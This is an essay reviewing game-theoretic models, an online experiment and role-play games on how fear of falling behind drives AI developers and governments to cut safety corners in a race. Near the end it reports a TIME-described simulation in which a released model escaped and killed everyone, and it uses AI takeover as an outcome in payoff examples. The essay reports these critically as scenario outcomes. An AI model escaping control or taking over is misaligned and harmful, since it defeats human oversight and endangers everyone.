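Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk helps. Before deciding whether to build, each government announces either "dove" or "hawk". Most governments, which have high costs, say "dove" and hold back if the rival also says "dove". The toughest governments, which include all the committed racers, also say "dove" but then build against a rival that trusts them. Governments that are fairly tough, but not committed racers, say "hawk". If both say "hawk", both hold back, because a committed racer would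 have said "dove". If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.

A fairly tough government is willing to say "hawk" because it cares most about matching its rival. Saying so makes the rival more likely to build, but the government always knows what the rival will do. Its honesty also helps reluctant governments. When both sides say "dove", neither has to worry that the other is a fairly tough government that would build out of fear, so fear no longer spreads along the chain. A reluctant government still has to worry that its rival is one of the toughest, and it will hold back only if those are rare.

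In the example, committed racers have to be rare for this kind of equilibrium to exist. Suppose L is 1.1, so that without talk every developer races. If 5% of developers are committed racers, there is an equilibrium of this kind in which both developers hold back 39% of the time. The figure rises to 66% if 0.5% are committed racers, and to 86% if 0.05% are. If the share is above about 10%, no such equilibrium exists. Baliga and Sjöström show more generally that the chance of a race can be brought as close to zero as one likes if the gain from building alone, and with it the share of committed racers, is small enough. Talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where everybody knows that both sides are committed racers.

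Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three kinds of speaker. In 1912 Britain sincerely wanted to end the battleship race, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", but Germany took a hawkish position. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he accepted a limit on the German fleet of 35% of Britain's that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk about the Soviet Union but later reached successful arms control agreements with it.

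When Hassabis says that he would pause if all his rivals did, he is sending the "dove" message. In this equilibrium, the most reluctant and the most determined racers both send it, so how much weight it deserves depends on how many determined racers the listener thinks there are. It is also hard to imagine AI developers using such a code, because some would have to voluntarily announce that they are hawks, and everyone would have to treat a pair of hawkish announcements as a reason to relax. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

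### How a third party can start a race

Talk can also make things worse. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds a third player who can only make a public statement. This player is a hawk in country A who wants A to be aggressive and its rival, country B, to be peaceful. Everyone knows he wants this, but unlike B, he knows how much aggression would really hurt A. One of the paper's examples is Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, whose militants have attacked India at times when Pakistan's leaders wanted better relations.

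The hawk speaks only when A is wavering, because only then can he change what A does. If A is going to race anyway, or is too reluctant to be persuaded, a provocative statement would only alarm B. When the hawk does speak, B concludes that A is about to race, so B races too unless it is a type that never would. A expects this and therefore races, so B's conclusion turns out to be correct, but only because both sides acted on it.

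When the hawk says nothing, B also has reason to worry, because A may be so aggressive that it needs no encouragement. Baliga and Sjöström compare the hawk's silence to that of the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story, which did not bark because it knew the intruder.

In the example with L = 0.9 and 5% committed racers, each side raced 33% of the time. With such a hawk in A, A races 82% of the time and B 74%. This is also an illustration, not a result from the paper. The hawk speaks only about one time in six, and most of the damage comes from what B infers from his silence. Both countries are worse off than without him, and so are A's most aggressive leaders, because they also want B to hold back.

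It is also an equilibrium for both countries to ignore the hawk, but neither can safely do so if it expects the other to react. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may look weak and lose power. If the political reward for responding is large enough, the equilibrium in which both countries ignore the hawk no longer exists.

Few statements about AI would count as provocations in this sense. An investor who calls for a faster race every week tells a foreign government nothing about his own government's plans, because he would say the same thing whatever they were. A better example would be a usually discreet presidential adviser, known to favour racing, who suddenly announced that the country had to win no matter what. Foreign officials might reasonably conclude that the president was wavering and about to be persuaded. The US-China Economic and Security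 Review Commission's 2024 call for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project came fairly close to being a provocation, if Beijing believed that the commission knew what the US government was inclined to do.

Constant talk of a race can still do harm more slowly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, argues that because politicians describe AI as an arms race, every major player professes support for "responsible AI" while putting off concrete limits. In the example, such talk may lower k, because giving up precautions then does leaders less political damage.

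### When a racing rival makes restraint more attractive

The spiral and the provocation both require that a rival's racing make one's own racing more attractive. Two sides' actions are *strategic complements* if more racing by one makes the other keener to race, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other less keen. In the example, racing is a complement if L is larger than m, so that being left behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. It is a substitute if m is larger than L, as in the game of chicken.

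When the developers' choices are substitutes, uncertainty about the rival can reduce racing. If the two numbers in the example are swapped, racing alone gains 0.9 and holding back alone loses only 0.05. In that case, 90% of developers would race if they were sure that their rivals would hold back. Because they aren't sure, 49% do. Baliga calls this "deterrence by fear". The same effect can also encourage racing, since a developer that expects its rival to back down becomes bolder.

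A hawkish third party can no longer provoke anybody, because the statement that made B more aggressive would make A more cautious, which is the opposite of what the hawk wants. A pacifist in A can now make A back down, but B then becomes more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's campaign for Britain to give up nuclear weapons even if that meant giving in to communism.

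Baliga also asks when demands in a conflict are substitutes and when they are complements. He imagines two countries that share a territory and can each demand more of it. If fighting would do great harm, their demands are substitutes, because a country facing a rival that is sure to demand more would rather concede some land than fight. If fighting would do less harm and whoever moves first has a large advantage, their demands are complements, provided that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

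Whether racing to develop AI is a complement or a substitute depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In RAND's two-country model, a rival's decision to race makes one's own racing more attractive by c − r, where c is the shared risk from the first racer and r is the extra risk from the second. If the first racer creates all the danger, r is zero and racing is a strong complement. In the earlier example of two independent chances of disaster, c is 15 and r is 13.5, so racing is only a weak complement and fear of the rival hardly affects the choice. If the world could cope with one careless developer but not two, r could exceed c, and racing would be a substitute.

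*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint but each does better to race if the other does. The second claim is harder to accept. If a race is as likely to end in war or loss of control as the paper suggests, a country should at least consider staying out even when its rival has started, especially if joining would add much to the danger.

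A developer may even prefer to lose if carelessness exposes only the winner to disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that, in such a game, when the chance of disaster can reach 90%, the only equilibrium strategy among the four considered is to start safely and then copy the rival. Against a rival that is always careless, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and never faces the final risk. This makes the game closer to one with substitutes, although the player still becomes careless from the second round on. If both players shared the risk, coming second would give no protection.

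Complements seem to better describe how people in the industry currently see AI. Many argue that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and employees in *Pacing the Frontier* described pressure not to slow down alone. Both concern what a side loses by holding back alone. People in the industry may be wrong about r, which nobody has measured. If one side thinks toughness makes its rival back down, but the rival responds by speeding up, the first side will keep pushing and be surprised by the result.

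Fear can restrain states in another way when they choose repeatedly whether to arm. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) extends Baliga and Sjöström's game to a series of rounds in which two states decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons. A state still fears being left behind, but it also fears setting off a race with a rival that had no plans to arm. Under some conditions this second fear keeps even aggressive states from arming, and Balsgaard offers it as a reason so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons.

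He also found that peace becomes less likely if more states are pacifists that would never arm. In the one-round game, such states make others less afraid, as the developers with costs above 0.9 do, but in the repeated game they make aggression safer, because an aggressive state is less likely to meet a rival that will respond. An AI developer that promised restraint whatever its rivals did could therefore encourage ambitious rivals to race, even as it reassured nervous ones.

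### Fearful rivals and greedy ones

How to treat a rival that is already racing depends on why it is racing. Jervis set out two opposing accounts in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the *spiral model*, the rival is afraid, and threats make it more afraid, so the right response is reassurance. In the *deterrence model*, the rival is greedy and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, so the right response is firmness. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that the two models describe opposite mistakes, but in both, a government adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply.

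Firmness and reassurance can each do harm if the government applies them to the wrong rival. Firmness convinces a fearful rival that it was right to be afraid, while reassurance gives a greedy one time and a lead. Observers often describe the First World War as a spiral of mutual fear and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler, but the governments of 1914 and 1939 had to choose a policy without knowing which kind of war they would face.

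Seeing a rival race is only limited evidence of what it intends. In the example with L = 0.9, 33% of developers race and 5% are committed racers, so 15% of those that race are committed. A developer that sees its rival racing should raise its estimate that the rival is a committed racer from 5% to 15%, which still leaves odds of almost six to one that the rival is racing out of fear. When L is 1 and everyone races, a developer learns nothing from seeing its rival race.

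Kydd had already shown in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that this kind of suspicion can be reasonable. In his model, one state's buildup makes others think it more aggressive than before, because greedy states are more likely to build. Scholars had often attributed this inference to psychological bias, but the states in Kydd's model make it without any bias. Each state is also unsure whether its rival trusts it. This affects how it should interpret the rival's buildup, since the rival can have a good defensive reason to arm only if it doubts that the state is harmless.

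Kydd found that weak states, and states that stand to lose a lot from arms races and wars, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. This contrasts with Roussel and colleagues' result that, for some sizes of catastrophe, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Their states are competing for a prize and, unlike Kydd's, have no need to show what kind of state they are.

Suppose that a developer with L = 0.9 finds its rival racing, and that a fearful rival would stop if the developer stopped first. If there is a 15% chance that the rival is a committed racer, stopping carries an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, while continuing carries a loss of k. A developer with k = 0.3 should therefore stop unless it thinks the chance that the rival is committed is more than one third. This is the best case for reassurance, because it assumes that the rival notices the change,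 believes it will last and responds before the race is over.

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that Jervis's two models overlook states that are both greedy and insecure, meaning that they want to expand and are also afraid. Threats may increase such a state's fear, while concessions may encourage its greed. Glaser notes that the same policies can suit both this kind of state and one whose motives are unknown. In both cases the defender wants measures that deny the rival any gain without making it less safe, which is usually a reason to avoid offensive ones. An AI developer could do this by better protecting its own model weights, which would help keep a greedy rival from stealing the model and give a fearful rival little reason to feel threatened.

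Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argued that if a state's circumstances require a buildup, then building is its best policy even if it provokes a war. The races to worry about are those that a state's circumstances don't require, because they leave it less secure. So joining an AI race isn't necessarily a mistake, even if the race is dangerous. A government would have to compare racing with its available alternatives, one of which may be to hold back alone while a committed rival races.

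Governments will find this comparison harder for AI than for older weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so the parties are likely to disagree about the balance of power. In Baliga and Sjöström's original model, the two sides disagree only about each other's costs. Two governments in an AI race could each know that the other was afraid and still disagree about how much either would lose by waiting.

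*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies private types to AI directly, but the hidden intention is how a state would use powerful AI, not why it is racing. State A is developing powerful AI. Unless the game ends early, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to violate State B's sovereignty. An aggressive A would want to and a restrained A would not, but B can't tell which type A is. Only A's type is in doubt, so the mutual spiral that Baliga and Sjöström described can't arise. B can still be afraid, though, and learning why A is racing would not be enough to reassure it, because A may be racing only out of fear of B and may still use the advantage against B once it has it.

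## Uncertainty about how far the rival has got

A government may know why its rival is racing but not how close the rival is to winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI and finds that they are most careful when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Learning about a rival's progress may therefore make a government less careful, even though much of its fear comes from not knowing.

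### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

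A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is the *enmity* between them. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is the first-mover advantage as a share of what the winner gets. If the winner gets 100, the loser gets 40 and a disaster leaves everyone with 0, e is 0.6.

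Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is full. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The laggard gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would take an almost 20% chance of success. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3. The laggard could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

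More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the laggard can win with a safety just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which means that s can be at most Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity. Two hostile teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions at all.

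Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |

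In every row, the outcome is safest when teams don't know the gap between them. A team that knows the gap can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. Without that knowledge, each bit of safety it gives up improves its chances only slightly, but makes its own AI more dangerous if it does win.

Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e. When teams know only their own, the weak ones cut corners, and a disaster is most likely if both teams happen to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, a disaster is most likely if the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. As µ rises, capability matters more and corner-cutting matters less. The chance that both teams are weak then falls faster than the chance that they are close, so public information looks worse.

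More teams usually increase the danger. With µ = 1, full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. More teams can then lower the risk, because they are less likely to all be weak.

Unfortunately, teams cannot choose to be ignorant of their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to such ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has spent years training and selling models knows much more about its own capability. It can still keep its progress secret, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy hinders the trust an agreement would need.

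### How much a small lead counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to the model. If one of two states is ahead by d after subtracting safety from capability, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

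where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. If m is very large, the state with the better score almost always wins, as in the earlier model.

Their payoffs lead to a simple formula for two states that know they are level. If one of them lowers its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now a little more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when m × e × s/4 = 1/2, which gives

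s = 2/(m × e)

again up to a maximum of 1. The table shows how quickly precautions disappear as m rises:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of level rivals, full enmity | Safety of level rivals, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Disclosure can therefore have two opposite effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop precautions to get ahead. In a race that isn't very decisive, even evenly matched rivals stay fairly careful, so disclosure does little harm and stops weak states from taking risks without knowing how far their rival has got. In a very decisive race, the harm from discovering that the race is close outweighs this benefit.

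With µ = 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and m below 6, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is most dangerous if each state knows only its own capability. When m is above 6, it is most dangerous if both states know both capabilities. This threshold depends on the values chosen, and the difference in risk between the two cases can be small. If the better score always wins, the formulas from the 2013 paper give a risk of about 49% in both cases, compared with 20% if neither state knows anything.

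Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented this buildup. The 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, showed the Americans openly that they were slightly behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

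The missile example is limited evidence, because ignorance of the rival's progress can't have been the only reason for the buildup. The United States went on to build more than a thousand missiles by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also picked their cases to illustrate the model and don't test it against a wider set of races.

Their account of the atomic bomb is more useful because it shows decisiveness changing during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much difference extra effort would make, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. They spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

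This suggests being open early in a race and secretive near the end. But a state cannot take back what it has already disclosed, so rivals that have been open may know each other's position very well by the time the race becomes decisive.

The model has so far assumed that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but the eventual loser may also run dangerous tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions, the race becomes more dangerous in all three information conditions. With m = 10, µ = 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and two states that know nothing about their capability, the chance of disaster rises from about 11% to 51% if both states' precautions count equally. The risk rises because each state's precautions still lower its chance of winning but now do only half as much to prevent a disaster.

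This seems to contradict the earlier result that a dangerous second racer can be a reason for restraint, but the two models combine dangers differently. In the extension of RAND's model, the second racer adds to the danger the first has already created. Here overall safety is an average, so a careful state can make up for only part of its rival's carelessness, and the rival can undo part of the state's care. If each developer has a separate chance of causing a disaster, one side's precautions keep most of their value as long as the other side is fairly careful too.

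### The side that is behind

In the 2013 model, when everyone can see who is behind, the laggard always loses and matters only because it forces the leader to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) gives the laggard more options. Each side's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the laggard may catch up. In every period, each side can wait and learn more, use a safer version of the technology now, or use a more powerful version now that it understands less well.

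If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by gambling, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck won't cheat if they are likely to be caught, and those far behind have given up. A runner who is a little way back may cheat because they can't win otherwise.

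So widening a lead doesn't always make a race safer. The two-year American lead that Amodei has suggested might give China less reason to gamble on a risky system if it made the race look hopeless. But if China could still win with such a system, it could have more reason to gamble, especially if it saw an American victory as a catastrophe.

Safety research can backfire in a similar way. Suppose a state could use a powerful system with a 30% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. If this persuades the state to switch, the chance of disaster triples. Stafford and colleagues find that once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals need less encouragement to use the powerful system.

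Who should slow down first, then? In Roussel and colleagues' model it was sometimes the leader, but the online essay *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that it should be the laggard. A laggard that is certain to lose gives up nothing by stopping, and if it stops, the leader can afford to slow down and make its AI safer. This requires four things to be true of the laggard:

- It cannot catch up at the current speeds.
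- The leader won't slow down enough of its own accord to be overtaken.
- The laggard would rather survive under the leader than have AI take over.
- The first to cross some threshold controls the world, so there is no second prize worth racing for.

The leader must be able to tell if the laggard starts again. It must also be sure that it would still win if both resumed, and that no new method will let the laggard jump ahead during the pause. The laggard doesn't need to be confident that the leader will pause too, since even a small chance of that is worth having if it loses nothing by stopping.

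The weak point is the assumption that the laggard is certain to lose. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the laggard, surviving under the leader is worth 0.4 and an AI takeover is worth 0. The risk of a takeover is 20%, or 12% if the leader pauses. If the laggard stops, there is a 30% chance that the leader will pause; otherwise it won't. Stopping lowers the risk to 17.6% and is worth 0.33 to the laggard. But if the laggard has a 3% chance of winning, racing is worth slightly more. If surviving under the leader were worth 0.8, the laggard would stop unless its chance of winning was above 12%. A leader that wants its rival to stop therefore has good reason to offer it a decent future if it loses.

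These numbers also explain why the result differs from that of Roussel and colleagues. In their example, the laggard would win an even contest 12% of the time, which is enough to keep it interested. The essay's author has since largely abandoned the argument, doubting both that AI will progress smoothly enough for it to work and that a short pause would come close to making superintelligence safe.

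A laggard that isn't certain to lose may agree to stop racing if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards of leading are high, whether the pact prevents a race depends on how far behind the laggard is.

### Going faster in the open

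The same models help explain the dispute between Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage over speed. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Kreps sees the long, murky period before AGI as the main danger. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

In the faster, more open race she prefers, governments and companies could follow each other's progress through published evaluations, disclosures about models and signs of how much computing power each side is using. She also expects AGI to help governments foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, which might prevent some crises. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't could be at a disadvantage.

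Brundage's evidence that competition leads to corner-cutting comes mainly from companies. They sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Better procedures might explain some of this, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. He gives examples of faults that got through. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

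Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support Kreps's proposal for openness as long as the race isn't very decisive, but they count against her proposal for speed. States are likely to see a race as more decisive when they expect quick and predictable progress, and openness about capability does the most harm in a very decisive race. Speeding up could therefore make the openness she proposes more dangerous.

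These results concern accidents, but Kreps is mainly worried about war. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models of ordinary arms races, better information about a rival's strength tends to reduce the risk. Openness could make war less likely but accidents more likely, and none of the models here compares the two effects.

Brundage is right that competition can lead to corner-cutting, which happens in all these models if enmity and decisiveness are high enough. But the models don't show that speed is the cause. In the 2013 model, which doesn't include time, teams cut corners because they are close to each other and hate to lose. Slowing down would change neither, but it could still help by giving developers time to learn how to make their systems safe, as waiting does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

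Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the murky period will last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, little of the period is left to shorten, and hurrying would use up time that developers need for precautions.

They have more in common on transparency. Brundage wants shared safety standards and audits, based partly on tracking the large computer clusters that train AI. This would reveal something about precautions as well as capability. But a leader that reveals its precautions without seeing its rival's could help that rival. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and visibly sticks to a safety level of 0.5, a hostile laggard knows it will win with any safety level below 0.2. Inspection is more likely to calm a race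 if it covers both sides and each can respond when the other reduces its precautions.

### How decisive the AI race looks

Nobody can observe decisiveness directly. The gap between rivals is easier to estimate, and ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. The value of such a lead depends on how predictable the remaining work is.

Suppose that the date when each side reaches AGI has a standard deviation of about a year, and that the two dates are independent. A side that is six months ahead then finishes first about 64% of the time. If the standard deviation is only three months, it finishes first 92% of the time. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, the second race is more than four times as decisive, although the lead is the same. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. With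 that lead, the leader would finish first about 79% of the time if the standard deviation were a year, and over 99% of the time if it were three months.

The AI race could be quite decisive even though forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Much of that disagreement is about how hard AGI is to build, and if it turns out to be harder than expected, both sides will be late. Only luck that affects the two sides differently can help the laggard.

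Copying and theft make a lead less decisive, while AI that helps build its own successor makes it more decisive. The six-to-seven-month gap shows that this second effect has not yet given American developers a lead too large for rivals to close.

American companies are probably closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, perhaps close enough for a single release to change who is ahead. If the lead keeps changing hands, being ahead at any one moment can't be worth very much, which suggests that the race isn't very decisive. But it also means that the companies are nearly level, and they know this because they sell their models. If the race were decisive, those are the conditions in which they would cut the most corners.

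The rivals' behaviour will depend on how decisive they think the race is. Two evenly matched rivals at full enmity would take every precaution if they believed that m was 2. If they believed that m was 20, because each expected the next model to settle everything, they would choose a safety level of 0.1, even if they were wrong.

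## How people and states have acted on the fear of falling behind

The models assume that players work out their best choice and take it. Evidence about what people actually do comes from an online experiment, role-playing games about AI, and past weapons programmes in which one country acted on a belief about another.

### A race between paired strangers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported the experiment in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each participant played a company competing with their partner's for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 participants. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

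In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, or 50 each if the players tied.

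A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played under only one of these maximums. The rules give these average earnings for one player in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
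|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two careless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so players have a reason to be careless even if they don't fear a rival. At the higher maximums, two careful players do much better, but each is tempted to play a few Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe round turns a tie into a win. Even when the maximum is 90%, that round carries only a 10% risk and raises a player's average earnings from 59 to about 99.

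The researchers publicly registered their predictions before collecting data, so they couldn't later change them to fit the results. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people who liked gambling, as shown by their choice among six coin-toss bets, to choose Unsafe at a different rate from people who didn't. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both maximums, and their taste for gambling didn't predict how often they chose it.

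Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment only after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Participants in the 10% treatment chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the earlier results is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis accounts for the pairing and for participants' age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. The researchers also ran the treatments months apart, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment and 23% in the 60% treatment.

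The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Conditional racers would behave this way, but some players may have wanted to punish the rival or may have just copied its move. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

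The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes people careless, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if first-round choices are left out. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was, if anything, associated with more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. No one played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the carelessness came from competition.

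These results may not apply directly to AI companies or governments. The participants were mostly young adults playing alone for a few pounds. They had two minutes for each decision and couldn't talk to each other. They saw immediately whether their rival had been careless, whereas an AI developer may never learn which tests a competitor skipped. The danger also fell only on the winner, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when their carelessness could harm everyone.

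The study gives some support to the models' assumption that people watch what a rival does and respond in kind. But its participants did not behave differently when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%. If leaders are like these participants, seeing a competitor slow down may do more to slow a developer than warnings about danger.

### Playing at an AI race

Role-playing games are closer to the real situation but much harder to control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions they ran of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI development, between September 2020 and July 2024.

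Four teams play as two governments, the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. In each turn, a team invents and takes up to two actions and decides how to divide its research effort, including how much goes to safety. It can keep its actions or its research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced systems in the game are roughly what this reference calls AGI, and a final roll determines whether such a system is safe.

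A typical session had eight to twelve players. Most groups knew more about AI than the public does, and in at least ten sessions more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Five sessions took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Of the 43 sessions, 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and no in-person session took place in China.

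When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a good deal of time telling governments that safety was important but neglected it themselves until late in the game. Spies stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every session. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one of the teams involved usually broke them.

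No team delayed the release of its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every session. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that some players did pause development earlier, before AGI, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. This pattern fits the earlier result that reciprocity works when the end of a race is distant and fails when it is near.

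The game's design could also have produced this result. A session lasts only a few hours, and players face no real consequences for what happens in it. The rules set victory conditions for each team. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and arranged the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it wants to cheat, which suggests cheating to players who might not have thought of it.

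The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the account of it, partly from memory. They filled in record forms for 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. They also saw players portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this is better evidence of how the mostly Western players imagine China than of China itself.

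TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. In one turn, when human-level AI was already close, no team spent anything on safety. Eventually a team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

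The players chose to race, but the moderator decided that the race led to extinction. According to TIME, the rules already assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session, said he hoped the players would leave with a more "visceral" sense of how fast things could go wrong. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the game, lists raising awareness among the game's aims, along with exploring plausible futures and finding critical decisions. Because people run the game partly to alarm its players, its outcome is poor evidence of how likely a disaster is.

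The game is better evidence of what tempts people. The rules didn't require the losing side to attack, but players repeatedly did so because they expected the winner to dominate them for good. The facilitators came to think that rivals need an agreement that protects the losing side's independence. RAND's two-country model is consistent with this view, because in the model a better outcome for the loser weakens the incentive to race.

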